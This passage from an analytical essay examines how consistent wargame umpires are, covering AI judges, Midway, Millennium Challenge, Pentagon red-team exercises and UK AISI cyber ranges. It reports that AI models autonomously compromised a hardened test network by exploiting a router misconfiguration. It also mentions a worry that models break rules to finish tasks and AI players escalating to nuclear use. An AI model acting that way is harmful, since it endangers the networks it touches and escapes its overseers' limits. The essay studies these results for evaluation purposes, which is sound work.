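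The release condition depends on a running total, which about 21 rulings raise or lower in each game. If a judge changes one ruling, the others usually keep the total on the same side of the threshold. But new agents take up the old work only if one particular action succeeds, and the nine games contain 15 rulings on that action, fewer than two per game. Changing one of these can reverse the result of a game because no other rulings offset it.

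Such a finding is exposed to changes in the judge's rulings. Suppose a free judge changes 15% of outcomes when it rules again, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 15 rulings changes is 1 − 0.85¹⁵, or about 91%. With a semi-rigid judge that changes 3%, the chance is still 37%. In Epstein's re-runs, the number of supporting games rose once, from the published six to seven, and fell three times. The only change in the first runs was the rise, so a reader who stopped there might have concluded that the published figure was conservative.

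But the count of rulings is only a rough guide. The finding that rested on 11 rulings moved less than the one that rested on 15, and less often than the one that rested on 76. How close each roll came to its target also matters, since an action that succeeded by ten points will still succeed under most other umpires. Epstein offers the rule as a hypothesis drawn from four findings, which seems the right level of confidence.

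Still, counting the rulings that a conclusion depends on takes little effort, and the result is often uncomfortable. If the company's tabletop report concludes that the team contained the agent within ten minutes, that conclusion probably depends on the single ruling that the revocation worked, however many other rulings the facilitator made.

### Whether human umpires agree

There appears to be no published experiment in which human wargame umpires ruled independently on the same moves, or ruled on them twice. The culture of the field may be one reason. *The Wargaming Guild* (Judge, 2019) describes wargame design as a craft that experienced practitioners pass on through rules of thumb, without agreed standards for judging the results. Peter Perla, one of the field's best-known writers, lists "not duplicable" among the defining features of a wargame. People who expect every game to turn out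 differently have little reason to test whether rulings are consistent. But two umpires can easily read the same written order, even if the whole game cannot be repeated.

The closest evidence comes from Baltic Cyber Shield, a cyber defense exercise in which six teams defended practice networks against real attackers. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey in which fifteen participants estimated, before the exercise began, how likely an attacker would be to take control of a machine by running code on it remotely, under eight sets of conditions. The researchers could check the estimates against what happened for only one set of conditions.

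For that case the estimates ranged from 50% to 99% and averaged 81%. The attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33%, which was below even the lowest estimate.

The experts' average estimate erred against the defense by 48 points, which squares to about 2,300, while the variance between their estimates was about 200. By the identity from the first section, bias accounts for more than nine-tenths of the mean squared error, so averaging the fifteen answers would hardly have helped.

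The direction of the experts' bias depends on what counts as an attack, which the questionnaire did not define. The researchers counted each burst of activity against one service as a separate attempt, but an expert might have pictured an attacker who keeps trying different tools until one works. By that definition the success rate was 100%, because every type of machine was compromised at least once, and the experts underestimated it by 19 points, a bias in favor of the defense. An umpire who rules on whether "the attack succeeds" has the same problem, and should first settle how many tries the attacker gets.

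Another weakness in the comparison is that the estimate assumed the attacker had a legitimate user's access to the service, which the researchers could not confirm for every attempt. But the experts' average estimate for attackers without such access was 52%, still well above a third. Their answers for that case also varied about twice as much, so how consistent a panel appears can depend on the question.

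Seniority is a poor way to choose among experts. The most accurate of the fifteen had 13 years' experience and claimed only middling expertise, and many of the others had stronger credentials. In a larger study, *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014) analyzed four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants and found no significant link between accuracy and either experience or self-rated expertise. Experts who agreed more with the others did tend to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.41. That is useful, but it explains only about a sixth of the variation in accuracy, and the fifteen experts at the exercise show that a group can be wrong together.

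This does not contradict Epstein's result that disagreement within the panel predicted nothing, because the two studies measured different things. Holm and colleagues used real outcomes to determine which people were accurate, while Epstein had only the rulebook for comparison and looked at which rulings differed from it.

People agree more in their judgments when they have less to imagine. In *Information sharing in interteam responses to disaster*, eight observers watched emergency services meet during a disaster response study and scored how well the agencies communicated, using a standard sheet with a scale from 0 to 2. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. But they were rating behavior they could see, such as whether people avoided jargon, while an umpire has to rule on something that nobody has seen happen.

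The evidence from sport is less encouraging. In *Reliability of subjective evaluation in assessing elite table tennis players' performance*, six experienced observers rated the same videos twice. Each observer's two sets of ratings matched fairly well, with correlations from about 0.6 to 0.86. Agreement between observers was barely better than chance on some measures, with kappa scores from 0.01 to 0.39 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The two statistics aren't directly comparable, since having one consistently stricter observer lowers kappa but not the correlation. Even so, an organizer who asked one umpire the same question twice and got similar answers could be too confident in them.

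If human umpires resemble those observers, they disagree with each other more often than with themselves, and it would take a second umpire to reveal most of their noise. Epstein's free AI judges disagreed with themselves nearly as often as with each other, so asking the same judge again would reveal most of its noise. This is a guess from table tennis, but an organizer could easily test it by giving ten umpires the same twenty written moves and repeating the exercise a month later.

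Such a test should ask for percentages. Mouat points out that people attach different numbers to words such as "definitely" and "impossible", and that no adjective means a 30% chance of success to most people. Two umpires who both call a revocation "likely" to work may disagree by 30 percentage points without knowing it.

### The case against relying on AI wargames

Epstein treats the noise of AI umpires as something to measure and publish. Riedl and Matlin (2026) are stricter. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, they argue that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check.

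Their concern is open-ended games, where a language model may play the actors, invent the next events, rule on ambiguous actions and write up the lessons. The model's text then determines both what an actor tries to do and what happens as a result. A human player can complain to an umpire about an implausible ruling, as Blue's air commanders did about their aircraft at night, but if one model fills every role, there is no separate player to object.

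Riedl and Matlin name five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination. Two of these directly involve umpires. Adjudication opacity means that outsiders can't inspect the basis for a ruling. Escalation through adjudication means that the way the umpire resolves moves makes a conflict grow, even if no player set out to widen it. Riedl and Matlin also say that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety in these settings. For now, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. A failure in such a test is informative, but in their view a good performance is not a safety case.

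Epstein's results support part of this. Every ruling in that experiment came with a written reason and a confidence score that a reviewer could inspect, yet the free judges still changed one outcome in seven on a re-run. A written record lets people challenge a ruling but doesn't make it dependable. But the semi-rigid results suggest that part of the problem is how much discretion the model has, which an organizer can change.

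Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Riedl and Matlin, but other writers disagree about the same issue. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an earlier article from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that giving more people these tools would bring more varied ideas into foreign policy. It also calls existing wargames costly and opaque, so each side says it is hard to see how the other's preferred method works.

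League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, want AI in wargames because AI will probably inform real national security decisions, but they want controlled experiments first. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and avoided it again when the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives caused the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, had blamed training data heavy with theories of coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right.

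They are just as critical of games played by people. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately account for error. They also list adjudication teams among the sources of uncontrolled variation. This is a problem for Riedl and Matlin, because if a game needs an auditable safety case before it may inform policy, many human-run games would fail too. No one has measured whether human umpires are any more consistent than Opus or Gemini, so it is reasonable to ask for the same evidence about both.

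Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game the way a professional does. Most of Cohen's reasons concern players. A model holds no grudge against the facilitator, doesn't forget things the way people do, and draws on more information than any human expert. These traits make a model a worse stand-in for a human decision-maker, but having no grudges and a good memory would make it a better umpire. Cohen's other worry, that models may break rules to finish a task, applies to umpires as well.

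Some practitioners would split the job, as Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) does by having AI draft the rulings and a person make the final decision. This keeps someone accountable for each ruling, but it helps only if that person can spot a bad draft. In the revocation case, the person would need to know how long the tokens last, and a judge AI that never reports being unsure wouldn't flag that as the fact to check.

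## Pressure on umpires to protect the plan

In Epstein's experiment, nobody was embarrassed when an action failed. A human umpire often rules on a plan that belongs to a superior or a paying client, and the wish to please them can bias many rulings in the same direction. Averaging several umpires' rulings wouldn't remove that bias if they all work for the same person.

### The umpire as the strongest player

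Downes-Martin argues in *Adjudication* that umpires are the dominant players in a wargame, especially when the problem is new, though wargamers usually think of them as impartial controllers.

With no past cases to look up, the umpire has to decide which outcomes are possible, which of them occurs, and what each team hears about it. Downes-Martin gives the example of information campaigns during a regional nuclear war, of which there have been none or almost none. The umpires' beliefs about how the world works then become the rules of the game, although the umpires usually know no more about the problem than the players do. If better experts are advising the umpires, he wonders why those experts aren't playing.

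The company with the misbehaving agent, for example, probably has no record of what such an agent does after losing its first credential. If the umpire believes the agent would stop, it stops, and the players spend the rest of the exercise dealing with a harmless program.

Downes-Martin also doubts that umpires notice the limits of their knowledge. He cites research in which the least competent people rated themselves well above average, and older, more experienced people overestimated their control over events that involve chance. He lists three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody in their field expected repeated experiments to give exactly the same results. The last condition describes wargaming well, and he thinks the other two are common among the senior people organizers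 invite as umpires and advisers.

The fraud comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many honest scientists presumably work under the same three conditions. The rest of the argument relies on psychology experiments, not comparisons of umpires' rulings with real outcomes. It gives good reason to think that umpires can bias a game, which is why Downes-Martin wants analysts to study them as well as the players. The direction of the bias depends on who has a stake in the result.

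### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes three groups who interfere with games: the game director's superiors, the senior officers who lead teams of players, and the sponsor who asked for the game. Few of them share the director's expertise in game design, but all of them outrank or pay the director.

He gives examples he saw himself. In one major game, a senior leader and a member of the sponsor's staff overrode the director's objections and changed the design partway through. The sponsor lost information it needed, and analysts could no longer compare results from before and after the change. In another, a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesigned the game during play because the director lacked the skill and courage to refuse. The redesign damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer.

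Both examples show only that rank can override expertise during an exercise, not that anyone was protecting a plan. In each case senior people changed the design of the game rather than a ruling, and the retired officer harmed the sponsor's interests. Downes-Martin's concern about sponsors who already have an answer and want a game to promote it is more directly relevant.

A working group of 17 experienced wargamers shared this concern. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the group recommended that sponsors and other people with a major stake play Red rather than play Blue or umpire, and insisted that Blue must be able to lose. The group thought deception could enter a game at any stage, sometimes through careerism but also through people who sincerely believe they are right and want to avoid anything that might contradict them.

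Even an honest umpire can therefore protect a plan. Suppose the head of security wrote the company's revocation plan, hired the facilitator and will decide whether to hire the same facilitator next year. The facilitator can rule that the revocation works without any trouble that day, but ruling that it fails would start an argument with the client in front of the client's colleagues. To win that argument, the facilitator would need to know a lot about access tokens.

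Downes-Martin advises directors to agree the game's objectives with the sponsor in writing beforehand. If seniors still order a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage, comply, and record in the report who made the change and how it affected the results. This preserves the evidence only if the same seniors do not alter or remove that record.

### The Midway games

The best-known story of an overruled umpire comes from the Japanese navy's rehearsal for its attack on Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku hosted the war games aboard the battleship Yamato from May 1 to 4, 1942. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, was the chief umpire and so judged his own commander's plan.

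According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, the officer playing the Americans sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which kept Akagi afloat. Kaga stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two more carriers.

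No records of the games survive, and the only participant known to have described the overruling was Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded Akagi's air group. He co-wrote a book about Midway in 1951 for Japanese readers who were critical of their wartime leaders. The museum lists several of his errors. He wrote that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a strike when American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that the aircraft were still in their hangars. He also misrepresented what he did at Pearl Harbor and falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender. He may still have described the overruling accurately, but no other account supports his.

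Even if Fuchida was right about the dice, Ugaki's number was probably the better estimate. B-17 bombers from Midway found the carriers during the battle, dropped dozens of bombs and hit nothing. *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017), an overview on an official US Navy history site, says B-17s dropped more than 320 bombs on Japanese ships in total, with no hits. If each bomb had a 1% chance of hitting, the chance that all 320 would miss was 0.99³²⁰, or about 4%. The true chance of a hit was therefore probably below 1%, although the calculation is rough because bombs from one formation tend to miss together. At 1%, nine hits would take about 900 bombs, and even Ugaki's three hits were generous to the Americans.

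Ugaki may have reached the better number for bad reasons. According to the museum, he doubted that the Americans would be so aggressive and trusted the carriers to defend themselves. The B-17s missed because high-altitude bombers could not hit a ship turning at high speed. That limitation did not apply to dive bombers, which destroyed the carriers, but Ugaki's confidence covered every kind of air attack. If he had written down his reason for the ruling, others could have seen the difference.

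The planners did not ignore the games entirely, either. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, points out that one result was an order to the carrier commander, Nagumo Chuichi, to keep half his torpedo bombers armed against ships in case American carriers appeared. Cox reports that Nagumo broke an order of this kind during the battle, when he rearmed his reserve aircraft for another attack on the island.

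Cox nevertheless tells a stronger version of the overruling as fact. In it, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what the American commander later did, and the results came remarkably close to the real battle. The umpire ruled them "impossible" and gave the Japanese their lost ships back. This version omits the land-based bombers, on which the best defense of Ugaki depends. Downes-Martin mentions that the Japanese also dismissed the possibility that American carriers would appear on their flank, so Cox may have combined two incidents. The same page corrects the claim that the Japanese were five minutes from launching, one of the errors that the museum attributes to Fuchida.

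Fuchida made the broader charge that Ugaki frequently set aside the umpires' rulings and that every operation in the games went off without the slightest difficulty. No one can confirm this, which limits its weight. A chief umpire might have good reason to change one result, but many changes that all help the same side are hard to explain as corrections.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, an American exercise held in July and August 2002, is much better documented because both the organizers and the opposing commander left accounts. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted. The exercise involved more than 13,500 people, cost $250 million, and combined computer simulation with live troops. The scenario, set in 2007, tested "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning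 quickly by using superior information. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, promised beforehand that Red would have free play and could win.

Red's commander, Paul Van Riper, was a retired Marine lieutenant general who had some reason to doubt this. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes an exercise the year before in which the White staff told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue had never known where they were. The staff had simply assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise supported its concepts.

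In 2002, Blue sent Red an ultimatum and moved a carrier group into the Gulf. Van Riper struck first, firing missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's defenses within about ten minutes. Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships, including the carrier and five amphibious ships.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) reports that the White staff settled on a very different number, ruling that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. The White staff then discovered that a software fault had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare removed every hit by an air-launched missile and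 found that this saved one ship, the cruiser Antietam. According to Van Riper, the White staff reached the official figure of four by working out the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF stands for joint task force).

Kernan defended the organizers in a press briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said live troops were waiting to carry out a landing and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He also gave reasons to distrust the original result. The real ships had to use training lanes close to the coast, so the simulation moved Blue's virtual fleet there too, much closer than the Navy would normally fight. The staff had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defense systems because they kept firing at commercial traffic.

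These are serious objections, and the naval officer's recalculation doesn't answer them, because it covered only missiles launched from aircraft. But other flaws favored Blue, which had weapons that would not exist by 2007. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more missile-defense interceptors than it could have owned, even if the first deliveries had come a year early. So nobody knows how many ships a real attack would have sunk. The exercise supports the narrower conclusion that Blue's commanders had not expected to be attacked first and in that way. The Blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, agreed, and later called it a disaster from which everyone learned.

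The staff refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. From July 29 the exercise director sent instructions to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Van Riper soon stepped down as commander but stayed as an adviser. The table lists some of the limits on Red that he described in his report, with the reasons he recorded.

| Limit on Red | Recorded reason |
|---|---|
| No major attacks at night, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock |
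| Turn on air-defense radars so that Blue can find and destroy them | Blue had not cleared the way for a scheduled live landing |
| No chemical weapons | First, out of character for Red's commander; later, Blue's response would be too highly classified |
| Surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| Put Red's commander where Blue can find him | Blue's sensors had failed to locate him |

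The night rule was in place from the start of the exercise, but the staff changed it twice in the first week. Under one version, Blue could start combat on land at night but Red could not. Kernan gave reporters yet another reason for the ban on chemical weapons: contaminated landing sites would have forced a delay that the aircraft schedule did not allow.

Some of these reasons are practical, since an unrestricted opponent could easily have wasted the time of thousands of troops. The last two limits are harder to excuse. The exercise was supposed to test whether Blue's methods could locate an enemy leader and concentrate force where it was needed, but when the methods failed, the staff gave Blue those results anyway.

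Van Riper was a party to the dispute, and Zenko notes that he was a prominent skeptic of the concepts who set out to expose their weaknesses. But the official report, which Zenko quotes, concedes Van Riper's main complaint. It says that the staff limited Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Kernan had told reporters that the organizers "did not preconceive anything".

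### Overruling, restarting and omitting

People often tell both stories as simple cheating, which lumps together three separate acts.

Overruling replaces one estimate of what would have happened with another, so it is a misjudgment only if the new estimate is worse. Ugaki's change was probably an improvement. The ruling on Blue's ships is harder to classify. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an umpire said the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war, which is an estimate people can dispute. But if the staff chose four because the exercise needed the other ships, the number was not an estimate, and nobody should use it to judge how well a fleet would survive.

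A restart keeps the recorded result but restores the lost forces so that people can practice something else. The staff could have recorded that Blue lost 19 ships in a flawed simulation, and then refloated them for the landing. Zenko defended the refloating to Jones on the grounds that the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without a fleet. A comment on the naval wargaming blog cites the historian Alan Zimm, who similarly argues that restoring the carrier Kaga made sense because the next operation could not be rehearsed without it. The commenter replies that this was itself a lesson, because a plan that needs Kaga has to change if Kaga is lost. After the real battle, Japan postponed and then canceled that next operation.

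Restarting an exercise doesn't invalidate the first result, but it can make later results look better than they are. Blue eventually won against an opponent who had to reveal his radars and surrender islands. The win showed that Blue's headquarters could plan and communicate, but gave no evidence that its methods would beat an enemy who was free to resist.

Omitting a result is a fault in the report, and it can happen even if every ruling was sound. The official account of Millennium Challenge included the lost fleet, but according to Jones it described the loss as only "moderately unsuccessful", and the public waited about ten years to read it. Earlier summaries seem to have been worse. The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the results from short presentations. It complained that they mixed events with opinions, and that it couldn't tell how far the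 exercise had included attempts to keep American forces out of the region. Red's most successful attack had been such an attempt. The board asked for a plain account of the fight, "good/bad/ugly". Van Riper's own report was secret, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it after a request, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

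Rules agreed in advance can make it easier to tell these acts apart. Yanoschik, writing from a US Army experimentation office, accepts that people will sometimes need to reverse a simulation's outcome, but requires that the procedure be fixed before the event, that every reversal be openly recorded, and that nobody use one to steer the analysis. Under this standard, the software fault at Millennium Challenge would have justified a reversal, which would have saved the Antietam. The need to keep enough ships for the landing would have justified a restart.

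A company can use the same distinction in a tabletop exercise. If the facilitator rules that the revocation failed but the managers still need to practise their customer calls, the facilitator can announce that the agent is contained. The report should record that the revocation failed and that the exercise then assumed containment. It would be misleading to record only that the team contained the agent and notified customers.

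### How often it happens

Neither story shows how often umpires protect a plan, because both became famous for embarrassing someone. People retell the Midway story because Japan lost the same carriers a month later. If Japan had won, few people would probably remember the dice roll, whatever Ugaki did to it. Millennium Challenge became public because Van Riper emailed colleagues and one passed the email to a newspaper. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) observed at the time that the official details stayed private, while the major leaks concerned how well Red had done. People have little reason to leak an umpire's decision to overrule a result to Blue's disadvantage.

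Broader surveys of the field don't give a rate either. Weuve and colleagues compiled their catalogue of wargame failures from discussions among practitioners, and the 2017 working group relied on its members' experience. These methods can identify how games go wrong, but they can't estimate what share of games do.

A useful count of changed rulings would cover a full set of exercises chosen without regard to their results. It would record each change, who made it, the reason they gave and which side gained. Suppose staff changed 40 rulings across 50 exercises and 34 of the changes helped Blue. That would be suspicious, but the original rulings might have been too harsh on Blue, as the nine hits at Midway probably were. To find out whether they were, someone would have to compare a sample of both the old and new rulings with live tests or real events.

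Even that count would leave out umpires who soften a ruling before anyone asks them to. An umpire who expects the admiral to object to nine hits can announce three in the first place, and the log will contain only an ordinary ruling that nobody changed.

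## Exercises in which only one side acts for real

Organizers who let only one side act for real can skew the result before any umpire makes a ruling. In many military exercises, Red breaks into a real network but isn't allowed to damage anything, so the defense tends to look better than it is. Many AI tests tend to make the attack look too strong, because the model attacks a practice network that nobody is defending.

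### Break-ins without damage

The longest record of held-back attacks comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that checks whether weapons and networks work under realistic conditions. It sends red teams against the networks of US military commands, often during large training exercises.

DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* reports that the people in charge of these exercises usually let Red break in and copy information, but seldom let it disrupt anything or use what it had stolen. Suppose Red copies the route of a supply convoy. A real enemy would attack the convoy, but in the exercise the convoy arrives on time. The commander learns that an intruder read some files, but gets no practice at fighting without the supplies.

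In fiscal 2015 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, covered 33 tests of systems the Pentagon was buying and 13 other assessments, ten at exercises and three at operational sites. Its *FY15 Cybersecurity* says that Red was often in a position to degrade missions, but exercise authorities seldom let it attack as fully as an advanced enemy would. The office therefore had little data on how far such attacks would spread or how long they would last.

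The office estimated the likely damage from the access that Red had gained, and in many cases concluded that the stolen information could have enabled catastrophic physical attacks. That may well be right, but Red demonstrated only the break-in. The damage is the office's own judgment, which may lean toward severe outcomes because the office's job is to find weaknesses.

The exercise authorities set the limits because they feared that cyber attacks would distract from a major exercise's many other training goals or make them impossible to meet. If Red shut down the network on the first morning, everyone who had come to practise planning air strikes would sit idle. The staff of Millennium Challenge 2002 faced the same conflict when they refloated Blue's fleet.

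In 2014, DOT&E accepted that limits on live networks were understandable. But it said commands should expect cyber attacks on every critical mission, so an exercise without them is unrealistic. It asked for more practice ranges, which are networks where Red can do damage without disrupting anyone's work.

### What a white card leaves out

Exercise staff can also use a white card to include an attack without risking the network. Suppose Red gains control of the server that schedules cargo flights. Red leaves it running, and the staff use a card to tell the flight planners that the server went offline at 09:00 and will return at 13:00. The planners practise working on paper while everyone else carries on.

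Because a card stands in for a real shutdown, the organizers don't find out whether Red's command would have worked, how long the planners would have taken to notice, or whether they would have mistaken the attack for a routine fault. The card's author chose the four-hour outage, so its length doesn't show how long technicians would need to restore the server. The author may also have missed some consequences. If the fuel system draws its data from the same server, a real shutdown would have stopped the fuel orders too, but in the exercise they keep going out.

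A white card can unfairly favor Red, if a backup server would have taken over within seconds, or Blue, who learns from the card that there is a problem and when it will end. The facilitator is also using a white card when telling the company's staff that their AI agent has begun editing customer records, which means the staff don't have to detect the change themselves.

Limiting the damage Red can do may even make defenders look worse at detection. According to DOT&E, defenders typically find intruders by recognizing known attack tools, noticing unusual activity or responding to an attack's effects. An intruder who isn't allowed to break anything produces few effects, which may partly explain the low detection rates the office reported in 2015. But an enemy who only wanted information would also produce few effects, so the low rates are still a reason to worry about espionage.

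### Defenses that held

Red sometimes lost. In Turbo Challenge 14, defenders at US Transportation Command quickly detected an attacker of intermediate skill and kept it from affecting their missions. DOT&E called this one of the few times a command had done so, and credited strong passwords, hardened public-facing servers, automated checks of network logs and good incident reporting.

The 2015 report adds more examples. Prompt software updates removed weaknesses that Red routinely used elsewhere. On one network, a rule that only approved programs could run kept Red from expanding its foothold. Layers of protection against phishing and similar attacks slowed Red and forced it to use more advanced tools. Elsewhere, a team searching the logs detected Red.

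These results are much better evidence than an umpire's ruling would be, because Red tried to get through and couldn't. They mostly concern getting in and spreading, which Red was allowed to attempt for real. The reports contain far less evidence on how a command recovers after a damaging attack.

Live play also exposed errors that an umpire could easily have made. In one 2015 exercise, defenders found an intrusion and worked together to shut down Red's access point, but Red had already moved to another foothold. In a tabletop exercise, an umpire would probably have ruled that closing the access point ended the attack. In another exercise, an operator noticed an odd change on a display and told the network defenders, who stopped the attack. A facilitator might have rejected that outcome as too lucky.

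How well a defense does also depends on how good Red is. During one exercise in 2015, the network's defenses held Red up until the office supplied tools from two specialist developers to get it through. Companies were hiring away Red's members in the same period. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported from the office's fiscal 2018 findings that Red teams sometimes had more difficulty getting in, which could mean that the defenses had improved or that Red had fallen behind. ExecutiveGov, another trade outlet, reported that a gap remained between the Red teams and the most advanced attackers, and that the teams needed more time to counter the defenders' fixes.

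DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, which covers 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, repeats the office's main complaint. Every exercise the office joined had a Red team, but participants seldom experienced realistic effects, for the same reason as before. The office warned that this gave troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence". It also listed ways the Red teams fell short of an advanced enemy, including too little time on the network, limited tools and unrealistic rules. An exercise or test lasts one or two weeks, while the attackers who broke into networks through the software company SolarWinds had months.

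According to the same report, Red had difficulty degrading critical missions when well-trained people actively defended a network built on "zero trust" principles, which require checks even on requests from inside. This suggests that a test without defenders leaves out something important, though given Red's limits, it doesn't show that such networks would survive a major power's attack.

Trends are hard to draw from these reports, partly because the sample changed. In 2015 the office said it would concentrate the next year's assessments on commands willing to permit realistic attacks. That was a sensible use of scarce Red teams, but it meant less evidence from commands that refused. If those commands had less confidence in their networks, the later results would make the Pentagon as a whole look better defended than it was.

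Some of the gaps remain. DOT&E reported in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it still had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's main set of warfighting systems could carry out its mission under cyber attack. DOT&E blamed this on too little testing and asked the command to schedule regular tests.

### A network with nobody watching

Tests of AI models often have the opposite flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them without human help. On its earlier network, The Last Ones, an attack took 32 steps. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also says that these networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

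Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far, is better protected. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists defenses including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The builders did not plant a way in. Each model started on an attacker's machine with no login for the network, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research area's main administrator account.

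OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, so that run was not a defeat. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

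This is strong evidence about the models' ability to attack. They found routes that nobody had deliberately left for them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that they can compromise a better-secured network without human help. Nobody needed an umpire to decide whether an attack had worked, because success meant recovering the password data.

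The test also showed that specialists had overrated a defense they knew in detail. The institute had spent five months on the network, a security company had helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." However, the network the models faced differed slightly from the one its designers had in mind. A mistake in a router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

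Because of that mistake, we don't know whether the models could have got in from outside unaided. The mistake doesn't make the network unrealistic, since DOT&E repeatedly found misconfigured systems on military networks. Other features of the test also make it hard to apply the result to a real company. The effects in the table are judgments, since nobody has run the test with each feature changed.

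| Feature of the test | Probable effect on the attackers' success |
|---|---|
| No security team and no incident response | Raised it |
| Router mistake gave access to internal services | Raised it |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Raised it |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Raised it, compared with a company that updates promptly |
| No employees to deceive and no neglected old systems | Lowered it |
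| No human steering the model | Lowered it |

OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were also off. That was appropriate for measuring what the models can do, but the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The missing security team is probably the test's largest gap. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, and a night shift that spotted it in the third hour might have disconnected the machine it was using. The team might also have missed the alerts, or closed one foothold after the model had moved to another. The test cannot show which would have happened. Even counting the alerts the models set off would not settle this, because the models had no reason to avoid them. A model told that an alert would end its run might be more careful.

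*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute's aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own, and none of this is a flaw in a test designed for that purpose. It would be a mistake, though, to read "all 12 runs" as the chance that an attack on a defended company would succeed.

The result also should not be applied to the company with the misbehaving agent. Zero Energy has no cloud identity service, and the company's problem depends entirely on how quickly such a service cuts off a token. The Pentagon's record offers little evidence on this either. In 2021 DOT&E complained that contracts with cloud vendors did not allow the military to assess the vendors' infrastructure independently.

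### Contests with live defenders

Some events let both sides act. The largest is Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia organizes every year. SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) describes more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, with defenders trying to keep essential services running during real-time attacks. Umpires have less to decide in these events because an attack has to get past people trying to stop it. But unlike a company's security team, the defenders know which days the attack will come and have little else to do.

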